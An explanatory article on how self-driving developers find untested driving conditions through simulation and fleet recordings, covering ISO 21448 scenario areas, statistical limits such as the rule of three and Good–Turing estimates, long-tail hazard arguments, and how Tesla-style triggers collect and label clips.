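# Simulation and Fleet Clips in Self-Driving Development: Finding Untested Conditions and What Remains

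## Why self-driving systems meet conditions nobody tested

A self-driving system is the set of sensors, computers and software that steers, brakes and accelerates a road vehicle. Before releasing one, a company has to show that it copes with traffic, which requires many examples of ordinary traffic and as many unusual situations as the company can find. Developers look for unusual situations in fleet clips, which are short recordings of sensor data and vehicle behaviour from vehicles already in use, and in simulated driving, where the software drives through a computed scene. The first global rules for fully automated vehicles, which a United Nations forum approved in June 2026, require manufacturers to combine evidence from simulation, track tests and road trials and to keep monitoring vehicles after release, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*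 (2026).

A self-driving car might reach a junction where smoke from a burning building is drifting across the road and a police officer in the junction is waving cars through a red light. Most human drivers would proceed slowly. The software has to detect a person in the smoke, recognise that the person is a police officer, interpret the gesture, work out that it applies to the car's lane, and follow it instead of the red light.

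Every part of that scene can change. The person might be a firefighter, a road worker or a passer-by trying to help. They might signal with a baton, a flare or a shout, and the traffic light might be flashing, green or off. The scene also varies with the person's clothing, where they stand, which way they face, how thick the smoke is, the time of day, the layout of the junction and what the car in front does. With only four values each, these ten factors combine into 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, scenes. An eleventh factor with four values, such as rain, raises the count to about 4.2 million.

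On real streets, self-driving cars meet variations of the same situation, such as police directing traffic in different ways. CNET's *Waymo self-driving cars can now respond to traffic cops' hand signals* describes a video in which a car from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, waits at a dead traffic light for an officer's gesture. *‘You Stay!’* (Cole, 2023) recounts how police at a San Francisco fire used a flare and shouted commands to hold back another Waymo car.

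A simulator can handle a million scenes. At a hundred metres each, they come to about 65,000 miles, and Waymo reports tens of billions of simulated miles in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*. Choosing what to list is harder. Four values describe smoke only crudely, because it thickens continuously, and someone had to think of the ten factors. If an engineer never thought of road flares, no combination of the listed factors will produce one. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) proposes a more orderly list, which crosses road and weather conditions with 21 driving behaviours and attaches pass and fail criteria to each resulting family of scenarios. Such a grid protects well against overlooking a combination of listed factors, but much less against leaving a factor off the list.

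### Where the system may drive, and who is responsible

Developers make the problem smaller by limiting a system to an operational design domain, the set of conditions, such as roads, weather, speeds and times of day, in which they designed it to drive. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the examples of a feature for freeway traffic jams and a feature for one neighbourhood in good weather. California's Department of Motor Vehicles ties its permits to this domain. Before deployment, makers of vehicles other than heavy trucks must certify at least 50,000 autonomous test miles on public roads throughout the domain they intend to use.

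Restricting a car to a defined operating domain can exclude snow or motorways, but not a burning building. Smoke can reach a neighbourhood in minutes, even in good weather, and a domain that specifies rain and fog may not mention smoke. Testers also tend to assume orderly conditions inside the domain. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) list the usual assumptions: clear markings, unambiguous priority, no temporary construction sites, and other road users who obey the rules. An officer who overrides a traffic light violates those assumptions, even on a street the car drives every day.

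Engineers call such a scene an edge case, meaning a rare or unusual driving situation that a system may not have been built or tested for. Whether a situation is an edge case depends on the system, so the same gesture can be an edge case for one company's software and routine for another's. The long tail is the full set of these situations, which are individually rare but so numerous that together they make up a real share of the risk.

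Suppose, for illustration, that there are 10,000 types of rare condition and that each turns up once in ten million miles. A car then meets one of them about every thousand miles. A fleet that drives two million miles a week has about 2,000 such encounters weekly, but it meets any particular type only once every five weeks on average. A car driving California's 50,000 miles would probably never meet that type.

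Any quoted figure for coverage, the share of relevant situations that a developer has tested, needs checking because it depends on how situations are counted. If a developer tests 100 ordinary types of situation but none of the 10,000 rare types, coverage is about 1 percent when counted by type but close to 100 percent when weighted by how often situations occur on the road.

When a car reaches an untested scene, the outcome depends on whether a human is in charge. SAE International, an engineering society, grades automation from level 0 to level 5. Under its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), only systems at levels 3 to 5 perform the complete driving task. At level 2, the vehicle handles both steering and speed while a human supervises. This is driver assistance, and in its chart SAE (2022) tells the human "You are driving", even with their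 feet off the pedals. Level 3 falls between driver assistance and driverless operation, because the human may stop driving but must take over when the system prompts them. In driverless operation, no human in the vehicle is responsible for driving.

In the smoke, a supervising driver sees the officer and takes over. The driver is briefly annoyed, and the incident may leave a useful recording. A driverless car has to go, wait, or stop somewhere safe and perhaps ask a remote operator. Waymo argues that only fully autonomous miles bring a system to maturity, because human supervisors and simulations can hide novel situations. This argument suits Waymo, which runs driverless taxis and competes with firms that work upwards from driver assistance. But supervision can indeed hide errors, because when a supervisor brakes a second before the software would have erred, nobody sees the error unless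 somebody reconstructs it afterwards.

### Hazards without a broken part

In the smoke scene, the cameras work and the software runs as its programmers wrote it. The industry standard for such hazards is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). An older series, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 covers systems that have no such malfunction but can still behave dangerously, for example because they perceive their surroundings wrongly or make decisions that clash with what people expect.

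The standard's two main terms are "functional insufficiency", a weakness in the system, and "triggering condition", the circumstance that exposes it. As *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) summarises it, the weakness can lie in incomplete requirements or in technical limits. Smoke that hides the officer's hand exposes a technical limit, which a better sensor can fix. If the camera detects the hand clearly but the car stays put because nobody specified that an officer's signal overrides a traffic light, the requirements were incomplete and a better sensor would not help.

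ISO 21448 then sorts scenarios by two questions: does the developer know about the scenario, and does it lead to hazardous behaviour?

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: the developer has identified the scenario and the system copes | Area 2: the developer has identified the scenario and it can lead to dangerous behaviour |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: nobody has identified the scenario, and the system would cope | Area 3: nobody has identified the scenario, and the system would behave dangerously |

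The aim is to make the dangerous scenarios in areas 2 and 3 improbable enough to accept. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) notes the standard's caution that the size of an area in the diagram represents the number of scenarios in it and does not directly measure risk, which also depends on how often they occur and how badly they can end. A developer could deal with a thousand unusual but harmless scenarios and still miss one that kills people. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a literature review, notes that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but no metric for the size of the hazardous set.

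Fleet clips act on the bottom row by turning unknown scenarios into known ones. A recording of the officer in the smoke does this whether or not the car would have coped. Reichenbächer and Hipp, who work at Mercedes-Benz, argue that customers' cars are indispensable here because only those cars can capture a customer unexpectedly taking over, and because roadside observation at a few fixed points is unlikely to represent traffic as a whole.

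Developers use simulation to find unknown hazardous scenarios (area 3) and to check fixes for known ones (area 2). To find them, developers vary scenes until something goes wrong. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), a simulator runs scene layouts, and any layout in which the navigation software violates a safety boundary counts as a discovery from area 3. The scenario is now known, so it moves to area 2. Moving it to area 1, which contains known scenarios that are not hazardous, requires a change to the system, such as retrained software, a better sensor or a narrower domain. Developers can then rerun the scenario in simulation to check whether the change worked.

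A generator builds scenarios from parts that someone supplied or that a model learned from data, so how much of area 3 it can reach is debatable. It can combine an officer, smoke and a dead traffic light in an arrangement that nobody has run before, but it is less likely to produce a flare that nobody listed. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, reviewed ways to reduce the road testing that the standard implies and found none that could fully replace it.

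*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* points out that ISO 21448 allows for experiment and revision, but is based on the assumption that developers can write specifications complete enough to reduce risk to an acceptable level before deployment. The 2022 edition partly addresses this objection with a new clause on the operation phase, under which companies monitor vehicles in the field. Monitoring is prudent, but it also means that companies will discover some area 3 scenarios, those that are hazardous and unknown, in traffic.

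### One lane change, tested twice

A fleet vehicle may record a cut-in, where a car swerves in just ahead from the next lane and brakes. The danger depends on speeds and distances, so it can't be judged well from the label "cut-in" alone. Reichenbächer and colleagues therefore fit curves to each vehicle's position over time, so that a tester can rebuild the event in a simulator.

Suppose the recorded vehicle was travelling at 30 metres per second, its driver slowed at 2 metres per second squared, and a third car stayed 15 metres behind throughout. The developer's new software would brake at 5 metres per second squared instead.

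In an open-loop test, the recorded world does not react to what the system does. When the new software brakes, its car should be 6 metres further back than the recorded one after two seconds. If the test only replays the old sensor data, the camera images still come from the old position. If the test moves the car but replays the other vehicles along their old paths, the car behind runs into it after a little more than three seconds, whereas a real driver would have seen the brake lights. Waymo compares this kind of test to stepping into a video replay, where the traffic moves but does not react to you.

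In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change what happens next, including what other road users do. If the system brakes hard, the simulated driver behind it may brake, swerve or fail to react in time, so the test can show whether braking hard was a good idea. But modeling that driver adds a new source of error. If the simulated driver is slightly too alert, the test can miss a rear-end collision.

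Open-loop tests are still useful for narrow questions, such as whether the software detected the officer at all. They take few resources to run and can use real sensor data. However, they cannot determine how an encounter ends once the car does something different from the recording.

### From a recording to a release

Both methods feed the same development cycle. In outline, and with the officer in the smoke as the example, it has five steps:

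1. Record. A vehicle in use passes the junction while its sensors are running.
2. Select. Software on the vehicle or at the company picks this moment out of hours of uneventful driving.
3. Retrain. Engineers label what the clip shows, add similar examples and train the driving software on them.
4. Test in simulation. The new version drives the scene and variants of it, along with older tests, because training on one thing can damage another.
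5. Release. The new version goes out to the fleet, whose vehicles start recording again.

Waymo describes much the same loop, with automatic labelling before retraining and a separate safety review before release. The older tests in step four are important because ISO's areas describe a scenario together with a particular system, so a software update can make a previously safe scenario hazardous.

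A situation can drop out at any of these steps, and it matters which one. When a driverless car responds badly to a strange scene, people tend to say it met an edge case, but that phrase covers three different histories.

A situation may go untested because no vehicle recorded anything like it and no engineer thought to simulate it. The only remedy is to drive more, in more places, or to search more inventively.

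In other cases, the developer came across the situation but never tested it. The clip sat in an archive, or a car drove past the officer and saved nothing, or an engineer wrote the idea down and nobody turned it into a test. Driving more miles helps very little in these cases. The company needs to select clips better and build more tests. Until it does, the hazard stays in area 3, even though the company may already have the evidence on its disks.

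In the remaining case, the developer tested the situation but the released car still handles it wrongly. Sometimes the test showed the failure, and the company accepted the risk or shipped a fix that failed. Sometimes the car passed when it should not have, because the simulated smoke was too thin or the test was too easy. Li and colleagues give the example of a car approaching a green light at a distance that lets it pass without changing speed, so a careful system and a reckless one both pass the test. A mistaken pass is especially harmful because the company files the scenario under area 1 and stops investigating it.

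A bystander cannot tell these three cases apart. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* reports that a Waymo car tried to get past a highway patrol blockade in November 2026. The video does not show which case applied, and finding out requires the developer's recordings and test logs.

Even with the logs, someone has to decide how similar two scenes must be before a test of one counts as a test of the other. Li and colleagues checked eight openly available driving systems and found that, for most of them, passing a hard version of a test did not reliably mean passing the easier ones. A pass in thick smoke is therefore weak evidence that a system would pass in thin smoke.

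## What statistics can say about situations not yet seen

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the rate of an event that has not yet been observed. If the event has not happened in n miles, then with 95 percent confidence it happens less than about 3/n times per mile. For a company whose cars have driven a million crash-free miles, the strongest claim the record supports at that confidence is fewer than about three crashes per million miles.

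If the event has the same small chance r of happening in every mile, regardless of what happened in earlier miles, the chance of driving n miles without it is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−rn). This chance falls as r rises, and statisticians conventionally set the upper limit on r where it reaches 5 percent. Solving e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives rn ≈ 2.996, so r ≈ 3/n.

### How many miles it takes to show that a car rarely kills

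The best-known use of this calculation is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock published by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. *Driving to Safety* starts from the 2013 death rate for human drivers in the United States, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives about 275 million miles, all of which would have to be driven without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

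Testing the rates of more frequent events requires far less driving. To show that they match the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the cars need to drive 3.9 million miles without one. For reported crashes, they need 1.6 million miles without one. A developer can therefore drive enough before release to draw some conclusions about ordinary crashes, but not about deaths.

The figure of 275 million miles is also a best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. Once deaths occur, the developer has to estimate the death rate from the number of deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a human-level death rate to within 20 percent requires about 96 deaths, which means driving 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. Showing that a car is 20 percent safer than human drivers, with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, takes 11 billion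 miles. If the car is only 5 percent safer, it takes 215 billion.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and others relied on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. But the approximation works well for the 11-billion-mile test, which would involve about 99 deaths, and the 275-million-mile figure does not use it. Driverless Future, a commentary website, argues for counting fatal crashes instead of deaths, which raises 275 million miles to 291 million. Counting crashes is better, since a crash that kills three people is one event, but it hardly changes the conclusion.

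A more serious objection concerns the assumption of 100 cars. In a December 2025 mailing-list discussion, Derek Jones called the 400-year figure silly because 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass operation in the first place. Data from a large fleet can show afterwards that it was safe, as Waymo can now try to do with more than 200 million driverless miles, but those data do not exist when someone has to decide whether to approve the fleet.

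ISO 21448 uses the same formula to determine when testing can stop. As Betschinske and colleagues describe it, the developer picks a maximum acceptable rate of harm and an accepted chance, α, of passing a bad system. The required amount of driving is the natural logarithm of 1/α divided by the maximum rate. With α at 5 percent, this is the rule of three again. If the hazardous behaviour occurs even once during the drive, the system fails. The developer cannot simply extend the drive, because repeated extensions would give a bad system extra chances to pass. The developer may have to modify the system and start a new test.

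This rule often fails systems that are safer than required. A system with half the acceptable rate of harm has a 22 percent chance of finishing the distance without an event, and one with a tenth of the acceptable rate still fails about one time in four. A developer can decide in advance to allow one event, but the required distance then grows from 3 divided by the acceptable rate to about 4.7 divided by that rate.

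### The chance that the next encounter is new

The rule of three works for an event defined beforehand, such as a fatal crash. A developer searching for unknown situations needs to estimate how many of the unusual scenes its cars meet next will be of a type it has never recorded. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good found that the chance that the next such scene is of a new type is about the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the total number of unusual scenes met so far.

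The reason is that if an encounter's type occurs only once in the log, that encounter would have been new to a company that had all the others. This is true of no other encounters in the log. The share of encounters whose type occurs once is therefore a fair estimate of the chance that the next encounter will be of a new type, as long as it comes from the same kind of driving.

Suppose a fleet has logged 2,000 unusual encounters, and engineers sort them into types, 240 of which appear only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next unusual encounter will be of a new type is 240/2,000, or 12 percent. If the cars meet something unusual every thousand miles, they will meet a new type about every 8,300 miles.

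The estimate gives only how often new types will turn up, not how many types remain or how dangerous they are. The missing 12 percent could consist of a million types, or of only ten, which the fleet would soon find.

### Two worlds with the same hazard rate

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued for years that this difference determines whether a developer can make a car safe by driving it and fixing the problems that turn up. In two hypothetical worlds, a car meets a hazard it cannot handle once every 10,000 miles on average. The first world has 100 hazards, each appearing once per million miles, and the second has 100,000, each appearing once per billion miles. In both, a developer drives 100 million miles and then fixes how the car handles every hazard it has found.

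| After 100 million miles | World with 100 hazards | World with 100,000 hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters with a hazard | about 10,000 | about 10,000 |
| Average encounters per hazard | 100 | 0.1 |
| Hazards found | practically all | about 9,500 (9.5 percent) |
| Hazards seen exactly once | practically none | about 9,050 |
| Hazard rate after fixing all that were found | practically zero | 1 in about 11,050 miles |

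The 9.5 percent comes from the same formula as the rule of three. If a hazard is encountered 0.1 times on average, the chance of never encountering it is e^(−0.1), or 90.5 percent, which leaves a 9.5 percent chance of finding it. In the world with 100,000 hazards, the developer has therefore successfully repaired about 9,500 of them and lengthened the average distance between hazards by about a tenth. Reducing the hazard rate tenfold by this method would take 2.3 billion miles of driving, compared with 2.3 million in the world with 100 hazards.

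*Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) uses more extreme numbers. In its scenario with the longer list, there are 100,000 kinds of surprise, and each occurs once per 100 billion miles. After a billion miles of testing, the developer has seen 1 percent of them, and fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million to 1.01 million miles.

Real traffic is probably a mixture of the two kinds of hazard, which can make early progress misleading. Suppose half of the hazard rate comes from 50 hazards of the common kind and half from 50,000 of the rare kind. Repairs in the first 5 million miles double the distance between hazards from 10,000 to about 20,000 miles, but the next 95 million miles raise it only to about 22,100. A trend line drawn through the early results would greatly overestimate the later improvement.

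The developer can still find a warning in the log by checking whether hazard types repeat. After only a million miles, each of the two original worlds has produced about 100 encounters. In the world with 100 hazards, those encounters cover about 63 types, 37 of which have appeared only once, so the Good–Turing estimate is 37 percent. In the world with 100,000 hazards, nearly every encounter is the only one of its type, so the estimate is close to 100 percent. Both logs show the same mileage and number of encounters, so a company that reports only those two figures omits the most important information here, which is how many types have appeared only once.

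On his 2018 slide, Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution", another name for the long tail. By 2026 he was more definite. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he expects such a distribution for any vehicle in open traffic and doubts that developers will cover it through training in the foreseeable future. He supports this view with examples and experience, but no measured distribution.

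The main weakness of the two-worlds argument is its assumption that each fix removes only one hazard. Training on one situation can also help with similar ones. For example, a network that learns to obey a police officer with a flare may also do better with a firefighter holding a torch. If the 100,000 hazards fall into families of ten, and fixing one member fixes the whole family, the distance between hazards after 100 million miles rises to about 27,000 miles instead of 11,050. With families of a hundred, almost no hazards remain. The argument therefore depends on how far a fix carries over to related hazards, which developers can measure by training on some members of a family and testing on others.

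Koopman is also pessimistic about retraining, which he says sometimes fails even on the situation it was meant to fix. He suspects that systems that learn to drive end to end, from sensor data straight to steering, are especially hard to correct. He sees another option, in which the car detects that a scene is unfamiliar and requests help from a remote human. This could let the car survive a hazard that developers had not found. But learned systems tend to be overconfident in the scenes least familiar to them, so the car may not detect that it needs help.

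### The curse of rarity

A network may learn little from a rare event even after developers find it. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) use "curse of rarity" to mean that safety-critical events are so rare, in an environment with so many variables, that most driving data contain almost no information about them.

Liu and Feng's mathematical version concerns how neural networks learn. During training, the program calculates a small change to the network's parameters from each example, then averages these changes over a batch. Mathematicians call the average a gradient estimate. If only a fraction p of the examples is safety-critical, and the changes from the ordinary examples cancel out on average, the ordinary examples still add noise. Replacing their changes with zero would leave the expected result the same but sharply reduce the noise. Under Liu and Feng's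 assumptions, the variance, the usual measure of such noise, is at least 1/p times as high with the ordinary examples left in.

If one example in a million is critical, the factor is a million. The variance of an average falls in proportion to the number of examples, so the training program would need about a million times as many to get an equally steady estimate. Liu and Feng write that existing methods for unbalanced data can usually cope with ratios below a thousand, but the ratio in driving often exceeds a million.

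The theorem assumes that the size of the parameter change an example suggests does not depend on whether the example is critical. Liu and Feng consider this plausible mainly at the start of training, when the parameters are random. Once the network drives well, it should make larger errors on strange scenes than on empty roads, which should make the penalty smaller. But as the system improves, it also produces fewer critical events to learn from, which increases the penalty.

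The obvious remedy is to train only on the rare events, but someone must first define them. Liu and Feng (2022) note in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* that the network needs both crashes and near misses, because it must learn what works as well as what fails. Even in a recording of a crash, most of the seconds before anything went wrong may be useless. Developers can also use importance sampling, which makes rare events more common in simulation and corrects for this with weights, but the noise can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

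Liu and Feng say that the shape of the distribution, long tail or not, is not essential to their problem. This need not contradict Koopman, as the two worlds show. In each world a hazard occurs once in 10,000 miles, so if every mile supplies one training example, the noise penalty is about 10,000 in both. The worlds differ in how many separate hazards the developer has to find. A company in the world with 100 hazards still faces the curse of rarity, but it can collect a hundred recordings of each hazard and train on those.

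### Adding up the risk that remains

Regulators need an estimate of residual risk, the risk that remains after the developer has taken its safety measures. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes the standard approach. For each type of scenario, an assessor multiplies how often it occurs, how likely the system is to crash in it, and how bad the crash would be, and then adds up the results across the operational design domain. Continuous recordings from vehicles on the road can supply the frequencies, and simulation can help estimate the crash probabilities.

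This example uses two listed types of situation and counts only injuries. If the car meets an officer directing traffic once every 100,000 miles and injures someone in one of every 10,000 such encounters, that type accounts for one injury per billion miles. If cut-ins happen every 100 miles and one in 10 million ends in an injury, they add another injury per billion miles. The total for the listed types is then two injuries per billion miles.

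Types of situations that nobody has listed also add to the risk. In the log of 2,000 encounters above, the cars met something new every 8,300 miles. If the car also injures someone in one of 10,000 of those encounters, they add 12 injuries per billion miles, six times as many as the two listed types together. Good–Turing gives some support for the frequency, but the injury probability is a guess, since nobody can test a car on a situation that nobody has thought of. The total depends mostly on that guess.

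Betschinske and colleagues examine how far such calculations can shorten road testing. They start with automatic emergency braking, which can cause harm by braking for no reason. If the acceptable rate is one injury per 100 million miles, testing for injuries directly would take 300 million miles without an injury. But a false braking event injures someone only if a vehicle is close behind, its driver cannot avoid the collision, and the collision is severe enough. If each condition has a one-in-ten chance, one false braking event per 100,000 miles is acceptable, and the developer can demonstrate that rate in 300,000 miles without a false braking event.

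The three one-in-ten probabilities account for the entire thousandfold reduction in required distance. If each is really one in five, the required distance is eight times as long. Betschinske and colleagues point out that the usual calculation does not carry the uncertainty in these probabilities through to the result. They also cite a problem that matters more for self-driving cars than for emergency braking. A system that drives all the time influences which situations it gets into, so probabilities measured with one system may not hold for another.

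A developer can also split the system itself into parts. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) recommends building the estimate from uncertainties in the components, because estimating from whole-vehicle mileage leads to what it calls the "Approval Trap". Suppose a car has a camera, a radar and a lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and each misses one obstacle in a hundred. If they fail independently, all three miss the same obstacle one time in a million. By the rule of three, supporting a 1 percent limit for one sensor takes 300 trials without a failure, but supporting a one-in-a-million limit for the three together takes 3 million.

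The calculation in this example depends on the assumption that the sensors fail independently. If one obstacle in 10,000 stands in conditions that make all three sensors fail, the true rate of joint failure is at least a hundred times the calculated rate, and testing each sensor separately would not reveal the difference.

Betschinske and colleagues rated ten such ways of reducing road miles, and stress that the ratings are subjective. They rated moving the road test into simulation well for mathematical clarity but poorly for readiness, and it requires detailed knowledge of the system's internals. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) adds that an assessor who uses simulated scenarios must include the simulator's inaccuracy in the uncertainty.

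### Where the assumptions fail

These estimates all treat encounters as independent draws from a fixed set of situations. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) lists events that break this assumption: wildfires, blizzards, Halloween costumes, clock changes and coordinated attacks on the software. Such events affect many cars at once, and every car runs the same program with the same defects. A company that plans to fix each problem after it first occurs may therefore face several hundred occurrences in the same afternoon.

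Clustering also distorts the estimate. Suppose that a smoky day adds 500 encounters with police officers to the log of 2,000, all of a type already in the log. The Good–Turing estimate drops from 12 percent to 9.6 percent, although the company has learned nothing about other types. Counting each cluster as one encounter would help, but the engineers would have to agree on how to define a cluster.

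Agreeing on types is even harder. Koopman compares a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign with a construction worker holding up a stop sign on a pole. In the first scene, the car should stop, let the pedestrian cross if they want to, and then go, but in the second it should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign. Software that labels scenes by their contents detects a person, a pole and a stop sign in both scenes, so it may classify them as one type. The estimate of what is missing will be low if engineers merge types freely, because few types will then appear only once, and it will be 100 percent if they treat every scene as its own type.

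Driving conditions also change as new vehicles and road layouts appear, and a company that expands to another city starts sampling from different traffic. The human benchmark changes too. Kalra and Paddock note that American traffic deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

Software changes fastest. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, warns that every update, perhaps every week, potentially invalidates earlier experience. A repair can introduce a new fault, so a developer who relies on road testing alone would have to reset the mileage count to zero after each repair. If a fleet drives 2 million miles a week and gets new software every week, a week without a death supports an upper limit of 150 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly 140 times the human rate. The fleet would have to go more than two and a half years without an update to reach the 275 million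 miles.

Resetting to zero is right only if the developer knows nothing else about the new version. Usually it knows a good deal, and Strigini argues for including this knowledge through Bayesian inference, which updates an initial degree of belief with evidence. Suppose an assessor is 90 percent sure that a new version causes one death per billion miles and sees a 10 percent chance that it causes one per 10 million. After 2 million miles without a death, the assessor should be about 92 percent sure of the lower rate, so the week of driving has added little. After 30 million, the assessor should be 99 percent sure, but one who started at 50 percent would have reached only 95 percent.

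Most of the confidence in a new release therefore has to come from evidence other than the miles it has driven. Kodiak, which develops self-driving trucks, for example, estimates collision rates from scenarios, risk factors and ways the software can fail, and compares the result with human baselines. This kind of analysis can be updated for each version without waiting for millions of miles of driving, but it can only include failures that someone has put into the model.

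Developers also rerun their old tests on each new version. This works well for catching known faults that return, but much less well for catching new ones, because the tests come from what the developer has already found or imagined. In the world with 100,000 hazards, tests built from 100 million miles of driving would cover about 9,500 of them, so a new version could get worse at any of the other 90,500 and still pass every test.

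## How clips are collected from deployed fleets and put to use

The estimates above assume that a company has a log of the unusual situations its cars meet. Cars record too much for a company to keep, so the log depends on which recordings the cars save. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, says that the company's fleet can produce roughly 500 years of driving every day. He says that most of this driving is boring, and that collecting all of it and filtering afterwards would waste enormous resources.

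A rough calculation supports his claim. According to TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021), Tesla's 2021 training set held one million ten-second videos and took up 1.5 petabytes, an average of 1.5 gigabytes per clip. At that size, 500 years of driving per day would take up about 2.4 exabytes daily, nearly 1,600 times the whole 2021 set. Tesla therefore first filters footage on the car with triggers, which are rules or small models that select the moments to save and send.

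### One clip, from the road to the training set

*System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (Karpathy, 2025) describes such a trigger in detail. This European patent goes back to a 2018 application, when Andrej Karpathy ran Tesla's AI work. The design it describes may differ from what Tesla's cars run today.

Suppose Tesla wants recordings of police officers directing traffic. Engineers gather a few hundred images that show such officers and others that do not, and train a small classifier on them. The car's driving network already processes each image in layers, and the classifier takes its input from one of those layers, such as the second to last, rather than from raw pixels. Reusing this work keeps the classifier small enough to run beside the driving software, and Tesla can send out a new one without changing that software. Karpathy gives the example of a trigger for cobblestones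 that starts gathering images within minutes.

When a car approaches an officer, the classifier scores the image. The car keeps the recording if the score exceeds a threshold and other conditions hold, which can concern the car's location, the type of vehicle, or whether the driver recently switched off an automated driving feature. *How Tesla Continuously and Automatically Improves Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Capability* (codecompass00) adds that the car can use a map to switch on a tunnel-exit trigger only near tunnels.

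Another condition can limit a trigger to one clip every 30 minutes. This saves bandwidth, but a car that passes ten officers at ten junctions during a wildfire evacuation might send a clip of only the first.

By the time the score crosses the threshold, the officer may have been gesturing for several seconds. To save the beginning of a scene, a recorder needs a buffer, which is memory that holds the latest sensor data and continually overwrites the oldest. When the trigger fires, the car copies the buffer and adds the next few seconds. The buffer's length limits what engineers can learn. A ten-second buffer would capture the car's approach to the officer, but not the diversion sign the driver had followed two minutes earlier.

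The car then uploads the clip over Wi-Fi or a mobile network. It can also send the time of day, the type of road, the trigger's score, and the car's speed, braking and steering angle. At the company, a larger neural network can discard clips that are obvious mistakes, such as one of a shop mannequin in a uniform, before people look at the rest.

The company then labels the clips. When labelling a frame, it can use the frames that came after it, which the car did not yet have while driving. If an officer steps out from behind a fire engine, software can track the officer backwards through the video and label the half-hidden arm in the earlier frames. Tesla labelled its 2021 dataset by running networks that were too slow to use in a car, checking their output against radar, and having people clean up the result.

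That set contained six billion labelled objects, or 6,000 per clip. NVIDIA gives the frame rate as 36 per second, which means about 17 objects per frame. At ten seconds per object, labelling them all by hand would take one person 1,900 years of nonstop work. TechTalks notes that Karpathy did not say how much human effort the final corrections took. That effort matters because automatic labels can be consistently wrong. If the labelling network mistakes the officer's flare for a tail light in every frame, only a person is likely to notice.

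Finally, engineers decide whether the clip goes into the training set or the test set. According to Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR'21*, Tesla turned wrong predictions into tests and added similar examples to the training data. The two sets should stay separate because a network may pass a test on a clip it trained on simply by having memorized it.

A random sample of fleet driving would make a poor test set because most of it would be uneventful motorway driving. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (2025) says that Tesla instead uses its triggers to build a balanced set, a task he calls "extremely important but very tedious work". A balanced set contains a larger share of rare scenes than normal driving does, so its results do not translate directly into failures per mile. Software that fails 10 of 100 rare scenes and none of 100 ordinary ones fails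 5 percent of the set, but on the road it might fail once in a hundred thousand miles.

### What makes a trigger fire

In a supervised car, the simplest trigger for collecting a clip is the driver taking over. A takeover shows that the driver disliked what the software was doing or was about to do, and no one has to predict why. But the reason is often trivial, such as the driver spotting a parking space or getting tired of waiting behind a bus.

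Hard braking is almost as simple. The car saves a clip whenever it decelerates at more than, say, 4 metres per second squared, even when the human is doing all the driving. But this rule collects more clips from drivers who notice hazards late, because an attentive driver who sees the officer from 200 metres away and coasts to a stop doesn't trigger it.

Engineers can also use time to collision, which is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 30 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres per second has a time to collision of six seconds. *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that such measures can miss danger involving several road users, because they usually consider two vehicles at a time and apply a fixed threshold. For example, a cyclist riding level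 with a car in the next lane is not closing on it, so time to collision can miss the danger when someone in a parked vehicle ahead is about to open a door and force the cyclist to swerve.

Xiong and colleagues instead trained a network to predict from a scene's first few moments how risky it will become. On FLUID, a dataset of recorded traffic, the network scored 0.792 on a standard measure of ranking, meaning it ranks a hazardous scene above a harmless one about 79 percent of the time. This ranking is useful for deciding which stored recordings to examine first. As a trigger on millions of cars, the network would produce too many false alarms, because harmless scenes vastly outnumber hazardous ones.

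Another kind of trigger comes from shadow mode, in which the car runs driving software without letting it steer and compares the software's choices with the driver's. Before releasing a new network in 2021, Tesla put it through seven rounds of shadow mode, comparing its output with the older network, the radar and the driver's behaviour. After each round, engineers corrected errors and added data as needed.

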